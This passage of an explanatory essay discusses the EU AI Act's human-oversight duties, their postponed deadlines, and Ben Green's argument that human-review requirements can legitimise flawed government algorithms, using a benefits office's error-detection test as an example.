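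Article 14 requires the supplier to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice unexpected behaviour, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, stop the system safely, and stay aware of automation bias. Awareness alone may not be enough, since training on this bias did not fully protect the doctors in the Pakistani trial. Article 26 requires the office to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

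Baum and colleagues argue that anticipatory oversight is compatible with these duties. For example, readable records help people notice unexpected behaviour, and escalation conditions help them intervene. An organisation that substantially modifies a high-risk system can take on the duties of a provider, but Baum and colleagues leave open whether an office makes such a modification when it writes a detailed agenda for its agent.

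None of these duties apply to high-risk systems yet. They were due on 2 August 2026 for uses such as benefits, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists itself, including benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices.

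The Act requires effective oversight but sets no minimum time per file and no minimum detection rate. Oversight must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting, so regulators could object to 84 seconds per family. An office could also use this standard to argue that a trained official with a stop button is enough.

### Can oversight excuse a bad system?

Ben Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that these policies can do harm. He examined 41 of them and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. The policies then help to legitimise flawed systems, because a government can answer any criticism of its software by pointing to the official who checks it. They can also shift blame to that official and away from the people who chose the software.

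His criticism applies to an office that treats the caseworker's signature as a remedy for known faults. If she catches 30 percent of wrong recommendations, 35 of every 50 honest families the software wrongly selects will still lose their payments. The criticism doesn't apply to the parts of the AI Act that regulate data quality, accuracy and risk management.

Green would reverse the burden of proof by requiring an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that an algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The public would then review these justifications, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. The public might approve a harsh system, though, and during the review families would remain subject to the mistakes of the old process, which may be worse than those of the new one. A fair review would therefore have to compare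 the software and its human reviewer with what the agency does now.

Under Green's proposal, the benefits office would instead use the planted errors to run a test before it bought the software. It would test its own caseworkers at their normal workload and publish the result. If they caught 15 of 50 errors, the office could give them more time and test again. If they still caught too few, it would have to find software that made fewer mistakes or keep software out of decisions to stop a family's payments.
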